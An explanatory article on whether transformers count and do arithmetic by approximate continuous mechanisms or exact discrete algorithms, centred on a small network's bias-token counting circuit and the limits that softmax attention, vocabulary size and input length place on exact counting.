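# Approximate and Exact Computation in Transformers: How They Count and Do Arithmetic, and How to Test It

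## What is the difference between approximate and exact computation in a transformer?

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and computes an output from it. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Researchers have also trained small transformers from scratch to count and do arithmetic, and some of these get almost every test question right. They could do this in two different ways. One is an *approximate continuous mechanism*, which passes along a real-valued quantity with some error. If the right answer is 7, the network may compute 6.9, which is close enough for it to output 7. The answer is right only while the error stays small compared with the gap between neighbouring answers. The other is an *exact discrete algorithm*, a sequence of steps on discrete values that gives the right answer for every valid input, whatever its size. Column addition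 on paper is an example.

Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024) posed the question in this form in *Contextual Counting*, where they trained small transformers to count the ones inside marked regions of a sequence. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that perfect accuracy on numerical tasks may require algorithms too complex for a basic transformer to express. Golkar and colleagues proposed that transformers may not need such algorithms and may instead use "mechanisms that approximate continuous computations", helped by discrete operations such as attending only to the relevant part of the input. They made this proposal while discussing related work, and it is much broader than the one task they studied.

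The difference matters to anyone who relies on a model's numbers. Golkar and colleagues had scientific uses in mind, such as counting the receptors of one type inside a neuron. Several of their models did equally well on data like the training data, but some fell to chance level when the sequences were shorter or the number of regions changed. A user who had tested only familiar cases would not have known this could happen. The size of the likely error also matters. Being off by one in a count of 200 cells is usually harmless, but language models write numbers digit by digit, and an error of one in the first digit of 4,812 changes the answer by a thousand.

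### The parts of a transformer

A tokeniser first cuts the input into *tokens*, which can be words, fragments of words or single digits. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of real numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes each layer as adding its result to the vector at each position rather than replacing it. The running total at a position is called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so it works as the network's memory during a computation.

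Each layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information between positions. For the token at position $i$ the network computes a query vector $\mathbf{q}_i$, and for every token $j$ a key $\mathbf{k}_j$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_j$. The match between query and key gives a score, the softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad \mathbf{c}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$$

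where $d_{\text{key}}$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights are all positive and add up to 1. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 5 and nine irrelevant ones have a score of 0. The relevant token then gets a weight of about 0.94, and each of the others about 0.006. This is *selective attention*: nearly all the weight falls on the tokens that matter for the task. Softmax never brings the rest to exactly zero, so a little of the irrelevant values always leaks in. In *causal* attention, which most language models use, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions.

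The other part of a layer is the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. It applies a linear map, then a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and then another linear map. After the last layer, the network computes a score, called a *logit*, for every possible output token, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The *margin* is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. As long as the margin is positive, the correct token has the highest probability.

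Attention by itself does not depend on token order, so most transformers add a position code. An *absolute* code gives each position its own vector. These vectors are often learned, in which case positions beyond the longest training context have no trained vector. A *rotary* code rotates parts of the queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so the code affects an attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. Some transformers have no position code, but a causal one can still compute each token's position. If every sequence starts with a special token and position $i$ attends equally to itself and all earlier positions, the special token gets a weight of $1/i$, which later layers can use to determine the position.

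### Real numbers inside, discrete answers outside

A transformer that computes exactly restores its intermediate results to clean discrete values between steps, while one that approximates passes them on with their error. Both have activations (the numbers computed on the way to an answer) that are real numbers stored with limited precision, and both output discrete tokens. So neither decimals inside the network nor a whole number at the end is evidence of which kind of computation it used.

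Suppose a network stores a count of 7 as a single number. A stored value of 7.3 still rounds to 7, but 7.6 rounds to 8. Now suppose the value passes through ten steps, each of which adds an error of 0.1. Without rounding between steps, the value reaches 8.0, and from the sixth step on it rounds to the wrong number. With rounding after every step, each 7.1 returns to 7 and the final answer is correct. Errors in random directions do less harm because they partly cancel. If each step adds or subtracts 0.1 with equal chance, the total error after ten steps without rounding exceeds 0.5 about 11% of the time. But rounding can also hide a large error. If a single step adds 0.6, the value rounds to exactly 8, and later steps can't detect the mistake from that value.

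Can a transformer round at all? An MLP with ReLU computes a continuous function and cannot jump from 0 to 1, but it can climb steeply between them. The function

$$f(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac14) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac34)$$

is exactly 0 for any $x$ up to 1/4 and exactly 1 for any $x$ from 3/4 up. Yang and colleagues use it to clean up after attention. They make the scores sharp enough that looking up a stored bit goes wrong by at most 1/4, and the MLP then returns the bit without error. An exact algorithm can therefore run on soft, leaky attention. The catch is that they have to fix a maximum sequence length in advance to choose the sharpness, and beyond that length this version of the guarantee lapses.

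Other designs use the same trick more widely. *Statistically Meaningful Approximation* (2021) inserts correction functions between the layers of a network that simulates a Boolean circuit. Each function adds two ReLU layers and returns the intended value whenever the error is at most 1/3. *Loom* (2026) describes a computer built from eight transformer-style layers. The last layer returns stored bits to −1 or +1 if they have drifted by up to 0.1, which removes the errors of the first seven layers. People worked out the weights in all these cases, and most of the dispute is about whether training ever finds such correction steps.

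There is one place where every ordinary language model rounds, and that is between tokens. Once the model has chosen the digit 7, the next step starts from the token "7", however narrow the choice was. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, analyse this by comparing models that write out their intermediate steps as text with "latent" models, which feed their internal vector straight back in as the next input. For written steps they prove that small perturbations never change the final result. This is close to true by definition, since they count a perturbation as small only if it leaves the chosen token unchanged. The latent case has more content. After $M$ steps, the expected squared error in their model is

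$$\mathbb{E}\,\|E_M\|^2 = \frac{1 - L^{2M}}{1 - L^2}\, d\sigma^2$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the fresh noise that each step adds to each entry, and $L$ is the factor by which a step stretches the error it inherits. If $L$ is above 1, the error grows exponentially. If $L$ is below 1, it levels off at $d\sigma^2/(1-L^2)$. So passing errors on is not always fatal: a network that shrinks old errors fast enough can hold a value steady without ever rounding it outright.

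The measured scores loosely fit this picture. On GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, Zou and colleagues cite 42.9% accuracy for a model that writes its steps and 34.1% for a latent one. On ProsQA, where keeping several paths open helps, the latent model scores higher, at 97.0% compared with 77.5%. In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write out only the most informative tokens, about a fifth of each reasoning step, and keep the rest latent. This raised GPT-2's average accuracy by a relative 9.6% over fully latent methods. Restored values may explain the gain, but the written tokens also gave the model extra training targets, which could help on their own.

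None of this shows whether the computation within a single pass through the layers is exact or approximate. A model that writes a sum digit by digit rounds to a whole digit at each step, but it may still be estimating each digit before it rounds.

### Probes, patching and ablation

Researchers mostly use three tools to look inside a forward pass. One is the *probe*, a simple classifier or regression that they train to read some quantity, such as a carry, from the model's activations. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, stress that the probe does not interact with the network. It can therefore show that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. A classifier probe also sorts whatever it reads into classes, so it can report a carry of 0 or 1 even where the underlying value varies smoothly.

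In *patching*, the experimenter intervenes in the computation by saving activations from a run on one input and using them to overwrite the matching activations in a run on another, then observes the output (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). For example, the first prompt might be 52 + 31 and the second 52 + 36. If copying one activation from the first run into the second changes the answer from 88 to 83, that activation carries the information that differs between the two sums. In *ablation*, the experimenter instead removes a component, by setting its activity to zero or to its average over a dataset, to see what stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

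### The competing hypotheses

An **approximate continuous mechanism** should make small mistakes, mostly where the true quantity is near a threshold. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in the language model Qwen3-4B, which adds as if it held a slightly noisy real-valued carry and then rounded it down. Accuracy should decline gradually as inputs grow, because more terms add more noise or because the gaps between neighbouring values shrink. For example, a transformer often has to store a count $C$ as the fraction $C/n$ of the sequence length $n$, so neighbouring counts are 0.1 apart in a sequence of 10 tokens but 0.001 apart in one of 1,000. On unfamiliar inputs, answers should stay accurate while the quantity is within the range covered in training, and drift from the correct value outside it.

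An **exact discrete algorithm** makes no mistakes on valid inputs, so a transformer that has learned one should handle large or unfamiliar inputs correctly until it runs out of layers, precision or context. If the trained version does make a mistake, the error can be small or large, since one flipped bit can change a binary number by 1 or by 512. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest evidence that transformers can learn such algorithms. Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer to count upwards from one given number to another on sequences of up to 50 numbers, and it then counted through sequences of 100 almost perfectly. A short program can do this task at any length by finding the two endpoints, adding one to the latest number, and stopping at the second endpoint. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that transformers tend to succeed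 on longer inputs when the task can be solved by a short program in RASP, a small programming language modelled on transformer layers. They do not claim that the trained weights match the program, and they expect some decline with length because weights are continuous and precision is finite.

I think that experiment is limited evidence of exact computation, because the task is easy. The model writes down every number, which rounds its state at each step, and the test numbers could all have come from the range it saw in training. It could therefore have memorised each number's successor instead of learning to add one.

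However, the task is easy. The model writes down every number, which rounds its state at each step, and the training endpoints ranged from 0 to 155, so the model could add one by recalling a memorised list of successors.

*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory and concludes that current architectures struggle to implement exact algorithms, even though they excel at pattern matching and interpolation. One obstacle it lists is the difficulty of approximating discontinuities, and rounding is a discontinuous function.

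A **collection of memorised or heuristic rules** would produce answers without a general procedure or a single smooth estimate. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced arithmetic in several language models to a sparse set of neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as an operand falling within a certain range. The unordered combination of these neurons, which they named a "bag of heuristics", explained most of the models' accuracy. Suppose that for 47 + 36 one rule favours answers in the eighties and another favours answers ending in 3, which together pick out 83. If the range rule fails, the model may answer 73 or 93, so errors should be irregular and their size should depend on which rule failed. Accuracy should also fall, sometimes suddenly, on large or unfamiliar inputs that no rule covers.

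A model can also combine these kinds of computation. Golkar and colleagues propose one such mixture, in which the model selects a region almost discretely and then makes a continuous estimate of how many ones it contains. A small error in the estimate gives 19 or 21 instead of 20, but an error in the selection can include a neighbouring region with 40 more ones, which makes the answer far too large even if the estimate is good. A model could also recall small sums from memory and compute larger ones, in which case it would make different kinds of errors on small and large sums.

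## How does a small transformer count items in a marked region?

In the counting task that Golkar and colleagues designed, each input is a sequence of 512 tokens made from four symbols: 0, 1, an opening bracket and a closing bracket. The brackets mark off four regions that never overlap, and the model has to report how many ones each region contains. Golkar and colleagues give a 16-token example:

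`[ 0 ] [ 1 0 1 ] 0 [ 1 ] 1 [ ] 0`

The correct answers are 0, 2, 1 and 0. The 1 between the third and fourth regions belongs to neither, so a model that adds up all the 1s will fail.

The networks have an *encoder* and a *decoder*, each with a single block and one attention head. The encoder reads the sequence. The decoder receives four labels, one for each region, and outputs a probability for every possible count for each label. It gets information from the encoder's output through *cross-attention*, in which the queries come from the labels and the keys and values come from the encoded tokens. For most experiments, Golkar and colleagues reduced the decoder to its cross-attention, with no MLP. The logits are then a weighted sum of contributions from individual tokens, which makes the network unusually easy to interpret.

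They trained three copies of each configuration from different random seeds and scored the four regions separately, because a network can get three regions right and still fail on the fourth. This gave twelve results per configuration. The best networks ranked the correct count first in nearly 100% of cases and among their five most likely answers in every case. The most accurate network used causal attention, no position code and a beginning-of-sequence (BoS) token, a marker that starts every sequence and carries no information about its content. This network also performed best on unfamiliar inputs.

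### How the encoder tags each 1 with its region

All ones enter the network with the same vector, so the encoder has to add something that tells the regions apart. In the best network, each 1 attends only to the brackets before it. Suppose it attends to all of them equally. A 1 inside the $k$-th region has $k$ opening brackets and $k-1$ closing brackets before it, so the opening brackets receive a share of

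$$x_k = \frac{k}{2k-1}$$

of its attention. This is 1 in the first region, 2/3 in the second, 3/5 in the third and 4/7 in the fourth. For a 1 between regions the two kinds of bracket are equally common, and the share is 1/2. Attention then outputs a mixture of two value vectors, one for each kind of bracket, and the proportions of the mixture identify the region.

Golkar and colleagues sketch a proof that one causal layer without a position code can count the 1s in each region, for any number of regions and any sequence length. The trained encoder matches the construction. When they projected its attention output onto its main directions of variation, 1s from different regions appeared in different places, and all the 1s between regions appeared at the same point.

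The tag is a real number, so even the choice of region depends on a continuous quantity. The tags of regions $k$ and $k+1$ differ by $1/(4k^2-1)$, which is 0.029 for the third and fourth regions but only 0.0025 for the tenth and eleventh. The claim of "any number of regions" therefore holds in exact arithmetic, but a real network would confuse neighbouring regions once there were enough of them. With four regions, the tags are far enough apart to distinguish.

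The decoder has to use this tag to select a region. A dot product between a query and the raw tag rises or falls steadily with $x$, so it can single out the first region (the largest value) or the ones outside all regions (the smallest), but not a region in the middle. The encoder's MLP comes between tagging and selection and can transform the tag nonlinearly. Golkar and colleagues found that the regions are spread out in the decoder's keys and well separated from the ones outside, so the MLP presumably does transform the tag this way. For the label of a given region, the decoder then attends almost only to the ones in that region and the BoS token.

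### How the decoder reads the count

All the selected ones carry the same tag, so they contribute the same value vector. If the region contains $n$ ones, the output is

$$f(n) = \text{softmax}\big(n\,a_1\mathbf{v}_1 + a_B\mathbf{v}_B\big)$$

where $a_1$ is the attention weight on each 1 and $a_B$ the weight on the BoS token. The vectors $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_B$ have one entry for each possible count, which is the amount that the token adds to the logit of that count. Plotted over the possible counts, one of these vectors is a rising curve and the other a falling one. More ones give more weight to the rising curve, so the sum peaks at a higher count. Golkar and colleagues compared the formula with the output of the full network for several values of $n$ and found a close match.

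The BoS token looks like a bystander here, but without it the network could not count at all. Since attention weights add up to 1, a decoder that attended only to the $n$ ones would give each a weight of $1/n$, and the output would be $n \cdot \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{v}_1 = \mathbf{v}_1$ for every $n$. An average of identical things doesn't depend on how many there are. The BoS token works as a *bias token*, a constant reference that the ones have to outweigh. Let $b$ be its weight relative to a single 1, which is $e^{s_B - s_1}$ if the attention scores are $s_B$ and $s_1$. The total share of attention on the ones is then

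$$t = \frac{n}{n+b}$$

and the logits are $t\,\mathbf{v}_1 + (1-t)\,\mathbf{v}_B$. Everything the network can tell about the count is in $t$. Golkar and colleagues adapted this device from the proof in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) that a causal transformer needs no position code to compute positions.

The trouble is that $t$ rises by less and less as the count grows:

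| Count goes from | Rise in $t$ if $b = 10$ | Rise in $t$ if $b = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.076 | 0.0097 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.042 | 0.0090 |
| 20 to 21 | 0.011 | 0.0069 |
| 100 to 101 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |

A heavier bias token makes the steps more even but shrinks the steps for small counts. For a given $n$, the step is largest when $b$ is about equal to $n$, and even then it is only about $1/(4n)$, so the steps shrink as $n$ grows whatever the bias.

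Several experiments support the role of the bias token, which in these studies is a beginning-of-sequence (BoS) token. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, trained transformers to count a run of identical tokens up to 50. Without a BoS token, networks with a rotary code or no position code scored 2%, the score a network would get by giving the same answer at all 50 positions. With a BoS token they scored 100%. They scored 0% on counts from 51 to 100 either way, so the BoS token made counting possible only within the training range. Networks with absolute codes reached 100% within that range without a BoS token, presumably because the position codes already distinguish the tokens. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) studies a task in which every token reports how often its own symbol occurs, and finds that the BoS token also plays a special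 role in the trained attention pattern.

### Why the output widens as the count grows

Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, derive the same fraction for a single attention head that counts the spaces in a text, with a boundary symbol as the bias token. They also show how a classifier can recover the count from it. Let $t_c = c/(c+b)$ be the value of $t$ that belongs to the count $c$, and give $c$ the logit

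$$2\,t_c\,t - t_c^2 = t^2 - (t - t_c)^2$$

This expression is highest for the count whose $t_c$ is closest to the observed $t$. It can be split into the form that Golkar and colleagues found. The ones contribute $2t_c - t_c^2$, which rises with $c$, and the bias token contributes $-t_c^2$, which falls. The trained curves need not have exactly these shapes, but the construction explains why a rising and a falling curve are enough.

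It also explains why, as Golkar and colleagues noticed, the trained network's output probabilities are not sharply concentrated on the correct count and spread out more as $n$ grows. If training multiplies the logits above by a factor $s$, the probability of each count is proportional to $e^{-s(t-t_c)^2}$, a bell curve with constant width in $t$. Large counts lie closer together in $t$, so the curve covers more of them, and its width in counts grows roughly as $(n+b)^2/b$. With $b = 10$, it would be about 54 times as wide at a count of 100 as at a count of 5. The rate in the trained network may differ, since it depends on the learned curves.

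A wide distribution can still give high accuracy, because the network only has to rank the correct count first. But the correct count then leads its neighbours by only a small margin, so a small disturbance to $t$ can move the peak to the next count. The correct count would usually remain among the five most likely, which fits the combination of near-perfect top-1 accuracy and perfect top-5 accuracy. An approximate continuous mechanism should produce near misses of this kind.

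Shaffy and colleagues measured how this lead shrinks in a related model, a single head whose output passes through layer normalisation (an operation that rescales a vector to a standard length). The smallest lead was about $10^{-3}$ when the model had to handle texts of up to 100 tokens, and $10^{-6}$ for texts of up to 1,000. These figures exclude a learned factor that multiplied all the logits. Training did not succeed without this factor.

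In exact arithmetic, such a network would not have to make mistakes. Shaffy and colleagues prove that softmax attention with a classifier can get every count right up to any chosen maximum, with weights that stay bounded, because crowding brings the counts closer together without changing their order. A read-out that outputs the count as a single number cannot be exact with finite weights, because it needs the counts to be evenly spaced. The trained network's errors must therefore come from whatever disturbs $t$ or its interpretation: attention that leaks to irrelevant tokens, imperfectly learned curves, or limited numerical precision. The mechanism is approximate and continuous because the answer is right only while these disturbances stay small enough.

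The experiment's design favoured this result, though. A decoder without an MLP has no place to round the average before it becomes logits, so it could not have learned the kind of correction step that people have built by hand. Golkar and colleagues also trained networks with the MLP restored. They found much the same attention patterns and concluded that the overall algorithm is similar. Any rounding would take place in the MLP, but they did not work out what it does with the average.

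### What happens when the sequence or the number of regions changes

Golkar and colleagues then tested the trained networks on sequences of 300 tokens, and separately on sequences with three regions instead of four. Some networks kept their accuracy and others fell to chance, and a network that passed one test could fail the other. The results differed because the networks used different tokens as their bias.

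The best network trained without a BoS token tags its ones in the usual way, but its decoder attends to both the ones and the closing brackets. The brackets' value curve is almost identical to that of the BoS token in the other network. Every training sequence had exactly four closing brackets, so they served as a constant. Another network used the zeros instead. About half of the binary digits are zeros, so their number stays roughly constant as long as the sequence length does.

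The formula for $t$ implies how wrong the answers should be. The network has learned to interpret $t$ on the assumption that the bias has weight $b$. If the true weight is $b'$, the share of attention on the ones is $n/(n+b')$, which is the share that the network associates with a count of

$$\hat{n} = n\,\frac{b}{b'}$$

With three closing brackets instead of four, $b'$ is three quarters of $b$, so every count is a third too high. The table shows how this affects the three solutions.

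| Token used as bias | Sequence of 300 tokens | Three regions |
|---|---|---|
| BoS token | bias unchanged, accuracy holds | bias unchanged, accuracy holds |
| Closing brackets | bias unchanged, accuracy holds | bias falls to 3/4, so 15 should read as 20 |
| Zeros | bias falls to about 0.59, so 20 should read as about 34 | bias almost unchanged, accuracy holds |

Golkar and colleagues observed the pattern of successes and failures, but the sizes of the errors are only implied by the formula. Such errors would make nearly every count wrong and so reduce exact-match accuracy to chance, even though the answers would still rise in proportion to the true count. The zeros should also cause some error on ordinary data. A sequence of 512 tokens has about 252 zeros, with a standard deviation of about 11, so the bias varies by 4 or 5% between sequences, or almost one unit on a count of 20. Golkar and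 colleagues describe this network's performance on ordinary data only as good.

These failures support the proposed circuit, because the bias token explains which test each network fails. They have little to do with the precision of the count, since an exact program that divided by a hard-coded four would do just as badly on three regions. Golkar and colleagues report no ablation or patching, so these tests are the closest thing in the study to an intervention. A more direct check would be to insert a second BoS token into the best network's input. If the network treats both tokens alike, it should output about half of every count.

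A network may not learn to use a suitable constant even when the input contains one. One of the networks with a decoder MLP had a BoS token available but used the closing brackets instead. The two were equally reliable in the training data, so training did not favor the BoS token, which would also have worked outside that data.

The tests at new lengths used only shorter sequences, partly because networks with an absolute position code have no trained vectors beyond position 512. Shorter sequences tend to contain smaller counts, which are easiest for this circuit, so the results provide little evidence about counts larger than those in training. The classifier has a separate entry for each count, and it can't learn the right value for an entry that was never the correct answer in training. Longer inputs also make it harder for softmax to keep attention off irrelevant tokens. *When Can Transformers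 Count to n?* (2024) reports related experiments in which small transformers trained on short contexts failed to generalise to longer ones.

### Causal attention and position codes

Every network with non-causal attention, which also reaches later tokens, did very badly, even though a region contains the same number of ones read forwards or backwards. Region tagging explains this, because the tag on a given 1 depends on how many brackets came before it, and causal attention excludes later tokens. A non-causal network without a position code cannot solve the task at all, because `[ 1 ] 0` and `[ 0 ] 1` contain the same tokens and it has to give both the same answer.

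A position code could in principle make up for this. Golkar and colleagues prove that an absolute code would need vectors at least as long as the sequence to reproduce a causal pattern exactly. They argue that rotary codes cannot reproduce it either, because the attention scores depend only on the distance between two tokens and so are the same in both directions. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* gives reason to doubt that argument. Its formula for rotary attention contains the signed difference between the positions, so a bracket three places before a 1 can receive a different score from a bracket three places after it. The non-causal networks did perform poorly, but their results with rotary codes need another explanation.

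Among causal networks, those without a position code reached the highest accuracy but often failed to find a good solution during training. Rotary networks found one much more reliably, and the best of them had the same circuit. Their attention scores came mainly from the most slowly rotating parts of the vectors, which position hardly affects, so they had in effect learned to ignore the code. They also did much better with three regions. Golkar and colleagues leave open what leads training to one solution rather than another. These comparisons are rough because each configuration was trained with three seeds.

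Networks with absolute codes did considerably worse. Training could have set their position vectors to zero, so they could represent everything that a network without a code can. Instead, they learned to attend to particular places in the sequence, although no place was special. The resulting solutions were ad hoc estimates that Golkar and colleagues could not fully interpret. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) gives a reason to expect errors when lengths change. If an attention head learns to attend more to certain absolute positions, that bias is fixed after training and does not shift when the target moves.

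They also tried Alibi, which lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. With a strong penalty, the networks could attend only to nearby tokens and did no better than chance, as expected if processing a 1 requires information about brackets hundreds of places away. As the penalty weakened, their performance approached that of networks without a position code.

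### Do language models count this way?

In 2024, Golkar and colleagues also gave the task to GPT-4o, with four worked examples in the prompt. At length 512, it got 2% of the regions right when it answered directly and 21% when it first wrote out each region. These scores are now only of historical interest, and a model that can run code no longer has to count internally. In *Evaluating Prompting and Execution-Based Methods for Deterministic Computation in LLMs*, Yu (2026) had gpt-oss-120b count the zeros and ones in strings of 80 to 120 digits. It was right 56% of the time when it answered directly and 100% when it wrote a program for a computer to run.

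Parts of the small circuit occur in language models. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) finds attention heads in GPT-2 small, some in the first layer, whose output depends on how often a feature occurs in the text, with the BoS token as the reference.

In a closer parallel, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to count records scattered through long passages (*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*). When Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B answered without reasoning first, certain attention heads attended to most of the records at once. Removing these heads at the answer position changed the count by 54.5% of its true value in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers. Neighbouring counts were also harder to tell apart when they were large. In passages of about 1,000 tokens,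 the median accuracy across twelve groups of models fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. All of these results would follow if the models attended selectively to the records and then made a noisy estimate of their number, with large counts crowded together.

But the heads in Qwen and Gemma gather partial counts that earlier layers have formed, because the activations at each record already carry some information about whether it is the first, second or third. In the small network, all the ones in a region are interchangeable, and the count exists only as a share of attention. When Qwen and Gemma use reasoning, they instead list the records one at a time, attend mainly to the next record at each step, and track their progress much more cleanly.

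Other errors do not look like those of a smooth estimate. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven language models for the number of items in short lists. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5-32B was right on every list of ten items but only 5% of those with eleven, and it often gave a nearby even number when the true length was odd. An estimate whose spread grew with the count would make accuracy decline gradually. When the seven models were wrong, a linear probe could still recover the true count from their activations in 85 to 96% of cases. This suggests, though a probe alone cannot prove it, that many of the errors arise after the count has formed, when the model converts it to a written number.

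## What limits how exactly attention can count?

The counter in the marked-region task confuses large counts because attention outputs an average, and each extra item changes that average by less than the previous item did. The task was otherwise easy, since it used only four symbols, one sequence length and counts seen in training. More symbols, longer inputs and larger counts each place further limits on exact counting.

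### More symbols than dimensions

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* studies the task of reporting how often the last token occurs in a sequence. One layer can do this exactly if the token vectors have at least as many dimensions $d$ as the vocabulary has symbols $m$. Each symbol then gets its own axis, and attention weights all positions equally, so the output is a histogram with each symbol's share of the sequence on its axis. An MLP picks out the last token's share. To turn that share into a count, the MLP also needs the sequence length, because averaging gives the same result for a sequence and for the same sequence written twice.

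With more symbols than dimensions, some of the vectors have to overlap. Take three symbols in two dimensions:

$$\mathbf{a} = (1, 0), \qquad \mathbf{b} = (0, 1), \qquad \mathbf{c} = (0.6, 0.8)$$

The vectors of the sequence `a a b c` add up to (2.6, 1.8). The first coordinate should be the number of a's, but it rounds to 3 instead of 2 because the c counts as 0.6 of an a. With more dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. If the overlap is 0.05, rounding removes the 0.45 that nine c's add to the count of a's, but not the 0.55 that eleven add. So crowding turns an exact histogram into an approximate one whose error can grow with the length of the sequence. The paper proves that once there are at least twice as many symbols as dimensions, some sequences of length $n$ produce an error at least proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, whatever vectors the network uses.

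Another method avoids the crowding and needs far fewer dimensions, roughly $\log m$. The last token attends only to copies of itself, so each of $c$ copies gets a weight of $1/c$, and the MLP inverts this number to recover $c$. But to tell 20 copies from 21, the MLP has to distinguish 1/20 from 1/21, which are 0.0024 apart, and its width has to grow in proportion to the maximum sequence length.

The threshold $d = m$ is therefore a limit on the histogram method and not on counting in general. For any transformer with bounded weights, the paper proves that some sequence with $N$ copies of one token causes an error of at least

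$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac{C R}{m^{1/d} - 1}$$

where $R$ is the maximum length of a token vector and $C$ grows with the weights and the number of heads and layers. As $m$ grows, the second term shrinks and the guaranteed error approaches $N/2$. This happens very slowly when $d$ is large. With 100,000 symbols and 4,096 dimensions, which are plausible sizes for a language model, the theorem guarantees an error only once $N$ exceeds about $700\,CR$, and $C$ can be enormous in a deep network.

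The paper also tests transformers with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions on vocabularies of 16 to 512 symbols. Errors grew steadily with vocabulary size until the networks did no better than guessing the average count. With more dimensions, layers or heads, this happened at larger vocabularies. The steady growth in errors looks more like accumulating interference than the phase transition at $d = m$ that the paper describes.

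### Comparing tokens or keeping an inventory

*Counting in Small Transformers* uses a histogram task, in which the model outputs, for each position in a sequence, how often the symbol there occurs in the whole sequence. For `A B D D B B`, the correct output is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. The networks had one layer and took sequences of ten tokens from an alphabet of 32. The paper describes two ways to solve the task.

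In *relation-based counting*, attention compares the tokens. Each token attends to the copies of its own symbol and to the BoS token. The BoS token's share of the attention then indicates the count, much as in the marked-region circuit. All the information lies along one direction, so the MLP needs only one hidden neuron.

In *inventory-based counting*, attention only averages, and the MLP has one neuron for each symbol in the alphabet. If a sequence of ten tokens contains two D's and three B's, the residual stream at the position of a D holds the D vector plus the average of all ten token vectors. Its component is 1.2 in the D direction and 0.3 in the B direction. Each neuron subtracts 1 from its symbol's component and applies ReLU, so the D neuron outputs 0.2, or two tokens out of ten, and the B neuron outputs 0.

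Which method is available depends on small details of the architecture:

| How attention sets its weights | Strategy | Hidden neurons in the construction |
|---|---|---|
| Compares tokens, with a BoS token | relation-based | 1 |
| Compares tokens, no BoS token, no softmax | relation-based | 1 |
| Compares tokens, no BoS token, softmax | inventory-based | 32 |
| Uses fixed weights that ignore the tokens | inventory-based | 32 |

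The third row differs from the second because softmax attention takes a weighted average of the tokens' values. Without a BoS token, a component that all tokens share therefore has the same size in the output, however many tokens there are.

Trained networks broadly followed these constructions, although their weights did not match exactly. One relation-based network with two hidden neurons reached 99.9% accuracy. To see what its MLP used, the researchers fed it artificial mixtures of token vectors and changed only the share of the BoS token. The predicted count changed with that share, regardless of which other symbols were in the mixture.

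Both strategies pass the count along as a real number, but they compare symbols at different places in the network. In sequences of only ten tokens, the values for neighbouring counts are well separated, so many networks could still count with token vectors that were only nearly perpendicular. Softmax also helped, because it can reduce the weight on tokens whose vectors overlap slightly before their contributions are added.

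### Attention flattens as the input grows

Softmax can only suppress irrelevant tokens so far. If the highest and lowest attention scores differ by $\delta$, a single token gets the most weight when it has the highest score and the other $n-1$ tokens all have the lowest:

$$\alpha \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + n - 1}$$

For any fixed $\delta$, this goes to zero as $n$ grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that the scores of an ordinary transformer do have such a limit. The inputs come from a finite set, every layer is continuous, and attention only takes averages, so no activation can leave a bounded region however long the input is. They measured $\delta$ in the language model Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.69 across the attention heads, and the highest value was 14.78.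 The formula then gives these limits on the weight of one token:

| Number of tokens | Average head ($\delta = 5.69$) | Sharpest head ($\delta = 14.78$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | above 0.999 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 | 0.998 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.72 |

So dispersion is certain once the input is long enough, but some heads could remain sharp across hundreds of thousands of tokens. A small network can fail at much shorter lengths. Veličković and colleagues trained one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Sharpening the softmax whenever the weights were too spread out raised accuracy on the largest sets only to 14.0%.

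Counting is less affected, because averaging over many tokens does not require sharp attention. Its errors come from the weight on tokens that the network should ignore. In the average Gemma head, an irrelevant token gets at least 1/296 of the weight of a relevant one, so 4,000 irrelevant tokens weigh at least as much as 13 or 14 relevant ones. A network trained at one length can learn to compensate for this extra weight, but the extra weight changes with length, which changes the count that the network reads.

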